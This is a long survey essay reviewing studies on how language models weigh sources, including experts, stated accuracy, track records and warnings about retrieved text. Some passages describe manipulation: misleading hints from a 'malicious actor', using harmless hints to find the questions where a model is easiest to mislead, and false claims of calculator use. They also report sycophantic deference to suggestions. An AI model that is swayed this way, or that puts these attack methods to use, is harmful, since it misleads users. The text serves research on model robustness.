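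The second experiment showed models a disagreement between one human and another language model. The models rarely changed their answers. When the human was an expert, 91.2% of the changes on reading questions and 81.3% on moral questions moved towards the human. When the human was a friend, only 39.8% and 27.9% did. So the models tended to trust another model over a friend, and didn't favour humans in general.

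*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) seems to contradict the preference for experts. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but usually chose the algorithm when they had to bet on one of them. Even on heart disease, the task where the preference for algorithms was weakest, they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of cases and the human in 34.6%. However, an algorithm that predicts heart disease is a specialized tool, while Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts described the other source only as a language model. The way of measuring trust also matters, since what these models said did not match how they bet.

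*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. To each question it added a line saying that a person thought a particular answer was correct, and it varied that person's level of expertise. For medicine, the person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The clearest results came from an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. Without any endorsement, it got 54.3% right.

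| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy after a right answer | Accuracy after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The physician's endorsement nearly determined the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The first-year student's endorsement had, if anything, a slight negative influence, since accuracy was lower when the student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* also found that sources with more expertise had more influence on three small models answering medical questions.

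Other results from Mammen and colleagues are less clear. On the algebra questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points when a high school student endorsed a wrong answer and by 11.4 when a professor did. Adding an endorsement probably changed something besides trust, such as how the model handled the answer format, so it is safer to compare two kinds of endorser than to compare either one with no endorsement. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. But they read the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting the models write out their reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning would have helped.

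These effects of expertise are much larger than the effect of academic titles in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, probably mainly because the expertise was relevant to the questions. A physician should know more medicine than a first-year student, but a doctorate doesn't help anyone know Sarah Kim's date of birth. The contrast between sources was also stronger, because "first-year student" implies that someone is not yet qualified, while a person without a title may be well informed. Finally, Schuster and colleagues had one person contradict another, whereas Bajaj and Tiganj's first experiment and Mammen and colleagues' tests had no opposing source. Part of the influence measured in those two studies may therefore be the general tendency to follow suggestions, which Guo and colleagues found even when the hint came from the user's dog.

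Two further studies separate expertise from related cues. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the same false claim changed models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Models therefore probably don't defer to experts only to please the user. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* found that a sophisticated tone influenced some models more than stated credentials did.

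### Sources inside and outside their field

The influence of a source's label also depends on the topic. Khan and colleagues had models recommend papers for a seminar and varied the journal or conference named with each paper. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. When comparing online shops, they chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. These models therefore didn't apply a single ranking to every topic, and they seem to associate a source with particular subjects.

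Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found a case where this matching of source to subject made models disagree with people. An earlier study by Hoogeveen and colleagues had shown 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, profound-sounding statements from either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Guan used the responses of 301 of these participants, who rated the statements 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale when they came from the scientist.

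Guan gave the same statements to six models using two methods. The model answered either as itself or as one of the participants, based on that person's background and attitudes. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and method, the model rated the spiritual leader as more credible than the scientist. In the other two, the sources were practically tied.

Guan then wrote new statements that were just as meaningless and had the same sentence structure, but used the vocabulary of physics. The spiritual leader's rating fell in all twelve combinations, by 0.40 to 4.60 points, while the scientist's rating changed much less and usually rose. The scientist now scored higher in ten of the twelve. The reversal therefore came mostly from the spiritual leader losing credibility when he talked about physics.

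The statements have no real content, so neither source could have been reporting a fact. People who gave the scientist more credit for them were hardly better judges of the content than the models. Guan interprets the results as a preference for speakers whose role fits what they say. The models may have partly judged whether a spiritual leader was likely to say such a thing, which is easy to confuse with whether it is true.

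The evidence for the reversal is narrower than the number of ratings suggests, because Guan used only two statements of each kind. When models answered as themselves, Guan repeated just four different prompts for each kind of statement across the 301 trials. The two largest preferences for the spiritual leader, 4.60 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 3.92 in Llama 3.3 70B, came from these repeated prompts, in which both models gave the scientist the lowest possible rating every time.

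## Does trust follow how reliable a source is said to be?

An experimenter has to supply a source's reliability to judge whether a model trusts it too much or too little. Guo and colleagues stated a source's accuracy in the prompt for two small models and compared the results with Bayes' rule. Both models gave more weight to a source with a higher stated accuracy, but the difference was much smaller than Bayes' rule requires. They even moved towards the answers of a source with a stated accuracy of 0%.

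### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose a source names one of four possible answers to a question. It is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Call the answer it names X. If X is correct, the probability that the source names it is r. If another answer is correct, the source has to be wrong and then has to pick X out of three, which has probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, so the report should shift the log-odds of X by

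log(3r/(1 − r)).

For a source that is right 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.1 = 7. A reader who gave X a probability of 30% starts with odds of 3 to 7. The source's report of X multiplies these odds by 7, giving 21 to 7, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The other three answers share the remaining 25% in the same proportions as before, because the report is equally probable whichever of them is correct.

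The shift is zero when r is 25%, since a source with that accuracy is no better than guessing. Below 25% the shift is negative, because the source is right less often than a guesser would be. If a source that is right only 5% of the time recommends X, the probability of X should fall from 30% to about 6%.

The benchmark assumes that the reader accepts the stated accuracy, which a model may not do.

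### A formula for the effect of a hint

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For each model, they selected 800 questions and one answer to suggest for each, which could be right or wrong. They chose these so that the model's probability of giving the suggested answer without a hint was spread fairly evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. They sampled 500 answers per question in each condition from Qwen and Gemma, and 200 from SmolLM3.

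A professor's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08. To describe what happens to all four answers, Guo and colleagues use an exponential tilt. It multiplies the probability of the suggested answer by e^Δ and then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The size of the tilt is

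Δ = α(source) + η(question, answer).

The first term is the strength of the source, which is the same for every question. The second is how easily a particular suggestion sways the model on a particular question, regardless of the source. This second term averages zero, so a positive value means the model is easier to sway than usual.

A Bayesian reader's response is also a tilt, with α equal to log(3r/(1 − r)) and η equal to zero everywhere. The models' answers therefore change in roughly the form that Bayes' rule prescribes, but the size of the change varies from question to question. In Qwen, the effect of the dog's hint had a standard deviation of about 1.2 across questions, although some of that is sampling noise. The average difference between the effects of the professor's and the dog's hints was not much larger, at 1.46.

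The formula fits the data well. Guo and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Compared with assuming the hint had no effect, the formula's tilt reduced this gap by 92.7% to 97.8%. Fitting a separate shift for every combination of question and source reduced it by at most 2.3 percentage points more.

A formula with a separate term for each of 800 questions could fit well without predicting anything new. So for each question, Guo and colleagues withheld the model's responses to one of the three sources and predicted them. They estimated η from the other two sources, and α from the withheld source's effect on other questions. For example, they predicted how far a professor would sway a model on a question from how far a friend and a dog did, and from the professor's effect on other questions. These predictions were fairly accurate,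 with a mean error of 0.015 in Qwen, 0.026 in Gemma and 0.027 in SmolLM3. Without η, predictions that used only the source's average strength had mean errors of 0.057, 0.109 and 0.076.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training that rewards models for following hints could produce this pattern. They also tested the effect of stating a source's accuracy, because the pattern alone doesn't show whether a source has as much influence as it should.

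### Stated accuracy has too little effect

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen and Gemma on 200 questions each. The prompt described an independent predictor that was correct with a stated probability and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong answers. It then gave the predictor's answer. Only the stated accuracy changed between conditions. The table shows the average shift in log-odds towards the predicted answer.

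| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

As the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the benchmark shift rises by 5.89. Qwen's shift rose by 1.46, about a quarter as much, and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models even moved further towards a predictor with a stated accuracy of 1% than towards one with 5%.

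A 5% accurate predictor should lower a probability of 30% to 6%, but Qwen's average shift would raise it to 84%, and Gemma's to 66%. For a 95% accurate predictor, Qwen almost exactly matches the benchmark. A test that used only a very accurate source would therefore have made Qwen look well calibrated, even though it gives nearly all sources a lot of weight. Gemma gives too much weight to bad predictors and too little to good ones.

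The method probably understates the shifts at the top of the table, because with 200 sampled answers the estimated log-odds can't go above about 6. This limit can't explain why the shifts at the bottom are positive.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the results could be explained by the models favouring any answer that the prompt mentions. They used the hint "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)". The average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma, so both models can treat a report as evidence against an answer when the wording is direct. They don't seem to infer that a recommendation from a source that is nearly always wrong is also evidence against the recommended answer.

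### Malicious sources and warnings

Guo and colleagues also replaced the professor with "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The suggestion still raised the log-odds by about 0.44 on average in both models, enough to move a probability from 30% to 40%. This is much less than the effect of the dog, so the description did matter. There is no exact benchmark, because the prompt doesn't specify how much the malicious actor knows, but the suggestion should lower the log-odds if the actor knows the answer and leave them unchanged if the actor knows nothing.

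The shift varied widely across questions, and on many it was negative. In one response, Qwen reasoned that the malicious actor's answer had to be a lie and chose a different answer. In others, both models treated the suggestion as an instruction they had to obey. Some of the positive shift may therefore reflect misplaced obedience rather than trust.

The malicious hint tended to work on the same questions where ordinary hints had a large effect. The correlation between η, estimated from the three ordinary sources, and the malicious shift was 0.48 in Qwen and 0.55 in Gemma. From 425 questions on which the suggested answer was wrong, Guo and colleagues then selected the 20% on which the friend had swayed Qwen most. On these, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a random selection. An attacker could therefore use harmless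 hints to find the questions on which a model is easiest to mislead.

Developers often try to protect a model by warning it about retrieved text. Guo and colleagues put the professor's or the dog's hint inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website, and in some prompts added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. Nearly all the suggested answers were wrong. In Qwen, the warning reduced the professor's effect from 3.67 to 1.71 and the dog's from 2.01 to 0.99. In Gemma, it reduced the professor's effect from 3.60 to about 2.06 and the dog's from 3.18 to about 1.63.

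The warning removed roughly half the influence, and the professor still influenced the models more than the dog did. A shift of 1.71 multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by more than five, so a warning helps models like these but is far from enough.

### Checking a model against its own estimates

Most real prompts don't state how accurate a source is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get around this by taking the benchmark from the model's own probability estimates. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, how likely some piece of evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence:

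P*(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X))].

Suppose a model gives X a probability of 40%, and gives the evidence a probability of 60% if X is true and 20% if X is false. After seeing the evidence, it should give X a probability of 67%. If it says 80%, it has overreacted relative to its own earlier probabilities. This check works even when there is no agreed right answer, and Atwell and colleagues applied it to judgments about morality and about what is acceptable in different cultures, and to forecasts of how a conversation will end.

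Atwell and colleagues use a separate comparison to measure sycophancy. One prompt adds that an unspecified person expects X, and the other adds that the user does. Either opinion could be evidence, so they count as sycophancy only how much further the model shifts when the opinion is the user's. They found such shifts in several models. The user's opinion mostly increased errors when a model overreacted to evidence, but it can accidentally bring a model that underreacts closer to the benchmark.

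The additional shift is sycophancy only if the model has no reason to think that the user knows more than a stranger does, and users often do know more, for example about their own conversations. The third party in *BASIL* also has no credentials, unlike the credible outside source that outweighed the user in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*

The Bayesian part of the test has a different weakness because it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that greatly overrates a source can pass if it also gives that source a very low probability of being wrong.

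### How much weight the model's own answer keeps

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, extend the benchmark to questions with any number of possible answers. Compared with any alternative answer, a source's report should shift the log-odds of the answer it names by

log(r/(1 − r)) − log ν,

where ν is the probability that the source, if it is wrong, would give that particular wrong answer. With three equally likely wrong answers, ν is 1/3 and this is the benchmark that Guo and colleagues use. With a thousand equally likely wrong answers, even a source that is right half the time should shift the log-odds by 6.9, because a random error would almost never produce that exact number. So a model that accepts a figure from a mediocre calculator isn't necessarily being gullible. The report is much weaker evidence if the source tends to make that specific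 mistake.

Kawada and Kellis also allow for models that underweight what they already believed. In their formula,

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + tilt,

where the log-odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one. For a Bayesian reader w is 1. In arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models, which ranged from about 4 to 70 billion parameters. With a weight of 0.4, a model that favoured its own answer by 10 to 1 would act as if it had favoured it by only about 2.5 to 1, even before the tilt towards the suggestion.

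All nine models gave the suggestion less weight when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. Models also adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. This extra trust is easy to exploit because anyone can falsely claim to have used a calculator.

By contrast, the nearly constant shift that Guo and colleagues found corresponds to a w close to 1, with estimates between 0.92 and 1.09 across the three models and three sources. The two results may differ because Guo and colleagues sampled answers to multiple-choice questions after the model had reasoned, while Kawada and Kellis read the probability of an answer directly and mostly used arithmetic questions. The constant shift may therefore not hold for every task.

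The damage from a bad source also depends on which mistakes it makes. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time when someone else suggested it, but accepted other, comparable wrong answers only 6.4% of the time. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a Bayesian reader would also find a suggestion more convincing if it already seemed plausible. But this tendency becomes dangerous when the source and the model share weaknesses, as two similar models might.

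Even a wrong suggestion can help a model when a problem is too hard for it. A wrong answer close to the right one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that models almost never solved alone, but lowered it to 40.8% on problems they always solved alone. Kawada and Kellis conclude that no rule based only on a source's reliability can determine when a model should consult it, because the model's own competence also matters.

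### Larger models

Guo and colleagues tested models with only two to four billion parameters, and leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A source reported the probability that a coin would land heads, and the prompt stated whether 95% or 55% of the source's earlier reports had been accurate. The model then saw new tosses of the coin. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report from the start if the source was unreliable and abandoned it if the tosses contradicted it, as a sensible reader would.

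Size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because two models with 27 billion parameters failed. The wording of the question also affected the results. When Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept to the source's figure after sixteen new tosses. The other five models revised it, but the weight they gave the report ranged from the equivalent of 11 tosses to 288. When the question was about the next toss alone, Llama revised the figure too, and the other models gave the report between 3 and 29 times less weight than before. The two questions should have the same answer, so any single measurement of how much these models trust a source depends partly on the question asked.

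When asked, frontier models can use sources' stated accuracies to calculate how likely an event is. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, problems of this kind. In one, sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model has to combine three conflicting reports with a 30% base rate and information about each source's past. The correct probability is 30.7%. When the prompt supplied every number, all seven models solved such problems almost exactly, although most answered only five source problems. Their estimates were less consistent when the prompt used only phrases such as "most sources are careful".

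These problems make it obvious that accuracy matters, because they ask for a probability and supply everything needed to calculate it. In the exam questions, the predictor's accuracy was a side remark that a model could ignore. Even when a model can evaluate a suggestion, it may not use that evaluation. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted 93% to 100% of suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

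## Do models use a source's track record?

Some models follow a source's track record, a list of its past claims and their outcomes, almost completely. Others ignore it even though they can identify which source has the better record. Unlike a stated accuracy, a track record gives a model something to check, but the model has to count the successes and decide how much weight to give them.

### Naming the better source and following it

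Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 fictional scenarios to separate these two abilities. In one, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and two observers later report different locations. The model has to say which location the evidence supports for 14:00. The prompt also gives the results of eight earlier reports from each observer. One observer was right seven times and the other four times.

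The second observer's record of four out of eight is no better than guessing between two options, so only the first observer's report is informative. A reader who assumes she is right seven-eighths of the time would put the odds in favour of her location at 7 to 1. Eight cases are a small sample, so a more cautious reader might put her accuracy at 80%, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Both readers would follow her unless something else in the scenario outweighed her report. If the records were swapped, both would change their answers, so their swap effect would be 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't count either answer as correct, because the scenario doesn't show which observer is right.

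The table gives results for eight of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last four columns show how many percentage points each cue changed the model's choices by.

| Model | Named the better source | Swapped records | Independent evidence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
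| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All eight models named the better source almost every time, but swapping the records reversed every choice GPT-6 Sol made and hardly affected the three Qwen models. The other five models were smaller, and none had a measured swap effect above 8.6 points. Occasional mistakes in identifying the better source don't explain the small effects. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had named the better source both times, its swap effect was still only 0.7 points.

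However, choosing the better of two unequal records is an easy test. When both observers had been right seven times, Qwen3.5-27B never identified the records as equal, and GPT-5.4 did so only 4.3% of the time. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol almost always did, and both also had large swap effects. In a separate check, Qwen3.8-27B gave both observers' exact scores in only 36.2% of cases. Some of the models that ignored the records may therefore have understood them less well than a score of 99% suggests. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a model that understands a record without using it. It reported 94.8% of the individual scores correctly, but its swap effect was only 6.3 points.

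Reasoning may also account for some of the differences. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning mode off, but used the provider's default settings for GPT-6 Sol, Grok and the other models they accessed through an online service. Reasoning can change how a record affects the answer. In their coin-tossing test, Li and colleagues found that reasoning models first wrote down how many heads a record contained and then worked from that number rather than from the record, so a miscount carries over into the answer.

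### Cues that compete with the record

A model that ignores track records may still pay attention to when the reported event happened, which Zhang and colleagues also varied. The trusted record describes 10:00, so a report about 08:00 is out of date and a report about 12:00 is newer. Every model in the table gave more weight to the newer report. Timing changed nearly all of GPT-6 Sol's choices and about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's.

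The order of the text should make no difference if all the times stay the same. But Qwen3.5-27B was 43.7 points less likely to choose an answer when the evidence for it came first in the prompt. InternVL3.5-14B, one of the smaller models, was 39.4 points more likely to choose it.

Another cue is whether two reports come from independent evidence. If two observers are each right seven-eighths of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that their claim is true by 49 when they looked separately, but only by 7 when both messages pass on what one of them saw. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which made limited use of track records, were the most sensitive to this difference.

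Zhang and colleagues tested independence more closely by building up the evidence in steps. They started with one message about one observation, then repeated the message, then had a second person pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second person an observation of their own. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 responded mainly to the new evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating the message changed choices by 2.0 points, adding the second person by 5.7 and adding the independent observation by 58.7. In GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.7, 1.3 and 75.0.

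This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that showing a table twice could reverse a model's preference between sources. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues told models which observation each message came from, while Schuster and colleagues repeated the table without explaining whether the second was a copy. Web pages rarely explain this either. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also reports that dividing the same content into different source records changes its influence, by an amount that varies between models.

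A cue's effect also depends on what else is in the scenario. Independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in the main test but by 42.3 in the step-by-step one. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues also varied whether both observers had been right seven times or both only four times, and that alone changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points. The records almost determined its answers, so independence could have little effect. A single number for how much a model values independence would therefore be misleading.

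Most of these differences disappear when the evidence is conclusive. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the binder's location at 14:00, all eight models in the table answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time. The models can therefore follow the scenarios, but they respond differently when the evidence is inconclusive. The way they weigh the cues can also change. Restating the facts and adding a rule for weighing them made track records much more influential in two of the Qwen models.

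### How far a record reaches

A forecaster who is usually right about the weather may know nothing about medicine. To test how far models extend a track record to other subjects, Guan invented a village, Harrow, where two men, Oren and Teo, predict the state of the river each week. The model reads a 20-week log in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. It then reads a claim by one of them about something else in the village and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely the claim is to be true.

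The claims came in eight pairs, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation of the same event. In one pair, a summer fever starts either in the goat pens or with the spirits of the burial ground. Guan measured the influence of the record as a claim's rating when the stronger forecaster made it minus its rating when the weaker one did.

All six models used the record for new river forecasts, including Qwen3.5-27B, which had hardly responded to records in Zhang and colleagues' test. The table gives the differences in points. In the last two columns, the model answered as a lifelong villager.

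| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as a villager | Spiritual causes, as a villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
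| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five of the six models used a source's track record when judging its claims about natural causes, but gave it little or no weight for claims about spiritual causes. Llama used the track record for new forecasts and almost nothing else, not even for other facts about the same river, such as whether the ford used to be deeper.

A floor effect could explain Qwen's small differences for spiritual causes, but it can't alone explain those of Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. When nobody endorsed the spiritual claims, Qwen rated them at zero, and these four models rated them at around 4% to 7%. A weaker endorsement had almost no room to lower these ratings, but a strong one could still raise the four models' ratings. If a model gives a claim a probability of 4% and fully trusts a source that is right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability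 to 27%. A source that is right half the time leaves it at 4%, so the difference between the two sources would be 23 points.

Guan's check supports this. Guan told the models in the prompt that they had lived in Harrow all their lives and that everyone there knew the river, the mill and the burial ground had spirits. The ratings of unendorsed spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek still gave the record much more weight for natural causes than for spiritual ones, but the gap disappeared in Qwen. The check is imperfect because the models gave only one response per prompt, and playing a believer may change more than the starting probability.

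It is less clear that the models were right to use a forecaster's record to judge claims about natural causes. Skill at predicting river levels is weak evidence about where a fever starts, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave it about as much weight for such claims as for claims about the river. DeepSeek also rated real religious claims, such as "God answers prayer", 31.5 points higher on average when the better river forecaster made them. People may reason similarly, but Guan's test of records has no human comparison.

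The forecaster's explanation of his success also mattered. In some prompts, the better forecaster said he read a marked post in the water every morning, and in others he said a river spirit showed him what would happen. His record was the same, but all six models gave it about 5 to 18 points less weight for natural causes when he credited the spirit. In Haiku and Qwen, the weight fell at least as much when he credited an intuitive sense of the river, so these two models may have given less weight to any method that nobody could check.

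One model, Sonnet, also applied the forecaster's record more widely when his explanation made it relevant. When Sonnet answered as a villager, the record counted for 20.8 points on spiritual causes if the forecaster credited the spirit, and 2.0 points if he credited the post. This is reasonable if spirits exist, since success at hearing from one spirit is some evidence that he can hear from others.

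### When the model has to remember the record

In both experiments, the prompt contained the whole track record, but a model that searches the web usually has to rely on what it learned in training about a website's reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* with 132 real news sites, using reliability scores that combine several existing sets of ratings. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, contains 4,248 questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973.

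The model first answered a question on its own. The next message attributed a figure to one of the sites and asked what the model thought now. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, regardless of how reliable the site was. Ashkinaze and colleagues then calculated source discernment, the rank correlation between a site's reliability score and how far the model changed its answer. The correlation is positive if the model changes its answer more for more reliable sites.

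Across nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.06. Overall, the models responded slightly more to a site's popularity (0.07) than to its reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for current models.

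The correlations probably make the models look worse than they are, because they use the raw size of each change, and a small adjustment to a country's population is numerically far larger than a big adjustment to a percentage. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared changes on the same question with the same degree of error, which avoids this problem. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. But this measure counts ties as half, and models kept their original answer in nearly half of all trials, which pulls the result towards 50%. Even so, models show little sign of adjusting much for a site's reliability without a reminder.

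A model can fail this test because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't use that judgment. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the external scores, so they were partly accurate. With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 when calculated from the external scores and 0.46 from the models' own ratings.

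The models therefore followed their own judgments of reliability much more closely than the external scores, and better judgments would probably help them. Ashkinaze and colleagues also conclude that models often fail to apply their judgments, because 0.46 is far below 1. Comparing it with 1 is too strict, since even a perfectly consistent model would change its answer by different amounts on different questions. But the prompt told the models to change their answers more for reliable sites, and they may use their judgments less without that instruction.

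The wording of the test could also have reduced the models' trust, because they had only the user's claim that the site had given the figure. Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated the test with two models. In one version, they said that a web search had verified the source's claim, and in another they presented the claim as a retrieved excerpt. The results were similar.

### How trust builds and breaks

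A source's reliability can also change while a model is working with it. Chen studied this by having three copies of each model play a series of escape games with a scripted partner whose accuracy the experimenter controlled. Each player knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes if someone submits all four answers correctly. A player who submits a wrong answer dies, and if nobody submits anything, the game eliminates a player at random.

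Players can pay a coin to see another player's puzzle and solve it themselves. They are never told that the partner made a mistake, but they can infer it when answers conflict or a submission fails. The model keeps a running summary of what has happened between games. The table compares this version with the baseline, which has no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game | Share of checks on partner, no memory | Share after first-game error |
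|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 23.6% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 25.6% | 21.7% |

When the scripted partner was always right, the four more capable models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks with memory than without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often with memory as without. Chen interprets the reduction as trust in a reliable partner, but the totals include checks on the other copies of the model. GPT-5.1 made only about 0.2 checks per game on the scripted partner even without memory, so nearly all of its reduction came from checking its own copies less. The result shows that models check less when the team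 succeeds, but it is only partial evidence that they learn to trust one member.

The effects of errors are better evidence that the partner's record matters. In one schedule, the partner was right for three games, wrong for two and then right again. Opus made 2.51 checks per game on this schedule, excluding the games with errors, compared with 1.33 when the partner never failed. An error in the first game had a similar effect in most models, although it made no difference to Sonnet's total number of checks. After that error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed many more of their checks at the partner. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading theirs across the team, including players who had made no mistakes.

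Trust recovered as the partner gave more correct answers, but more slowly than it had formed. Two errors in a row reduced trust more than two errors further apart. When the partner was wrong in the first two games, 57.3% of Sonnet's later checks were on the partner's puzzle, compared with 23.7% when the errors came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 52.7% and 36.8%. A model that only counted errors would trust the partner equally in both cases, and one that gave more weight to recent errors would trust it less when the errors came in games one and five. Chen suggests that the model's summary presents two errors in a row as evidence that the partner is unreliable.

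The comparison isn't quite fair, because the figures for the second schedule include three games in which the partner had made only one error. A rough calculation suggests this could explain more than half of the difference for Opus but less than half for Sonnet. The samples are also small, with ten runs for each error schedule and five for the partner who was always right.

Checking more did not make the teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score under every schedule, and 99% of its players' deaths in games with an unreliable partner happened because nobody had submitted an answer. GPT-5.1, which checked least in those games, had the highest score every time. These rankings depend on the game's rules, which penalise hesitation. A heavier penalty for wrong answers could favour more cautious models.

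## Do models allow for a source's motives?

Language models trust a recommendation less when the prompt states that the person making it will profit. They are much less consistent about this with real advertisements. An adviser who wants them to fail can often make them fail at tasks they could do alone.

A well-informed source may still be unreliable if it gains from misleading people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use the term "motivational vigilance" for the ability to take such motives into account. They compared language models with a benchmark that Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths developed for people in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (2024). In that study, people became more vigilant when an informant stood to benefit from influencing them.

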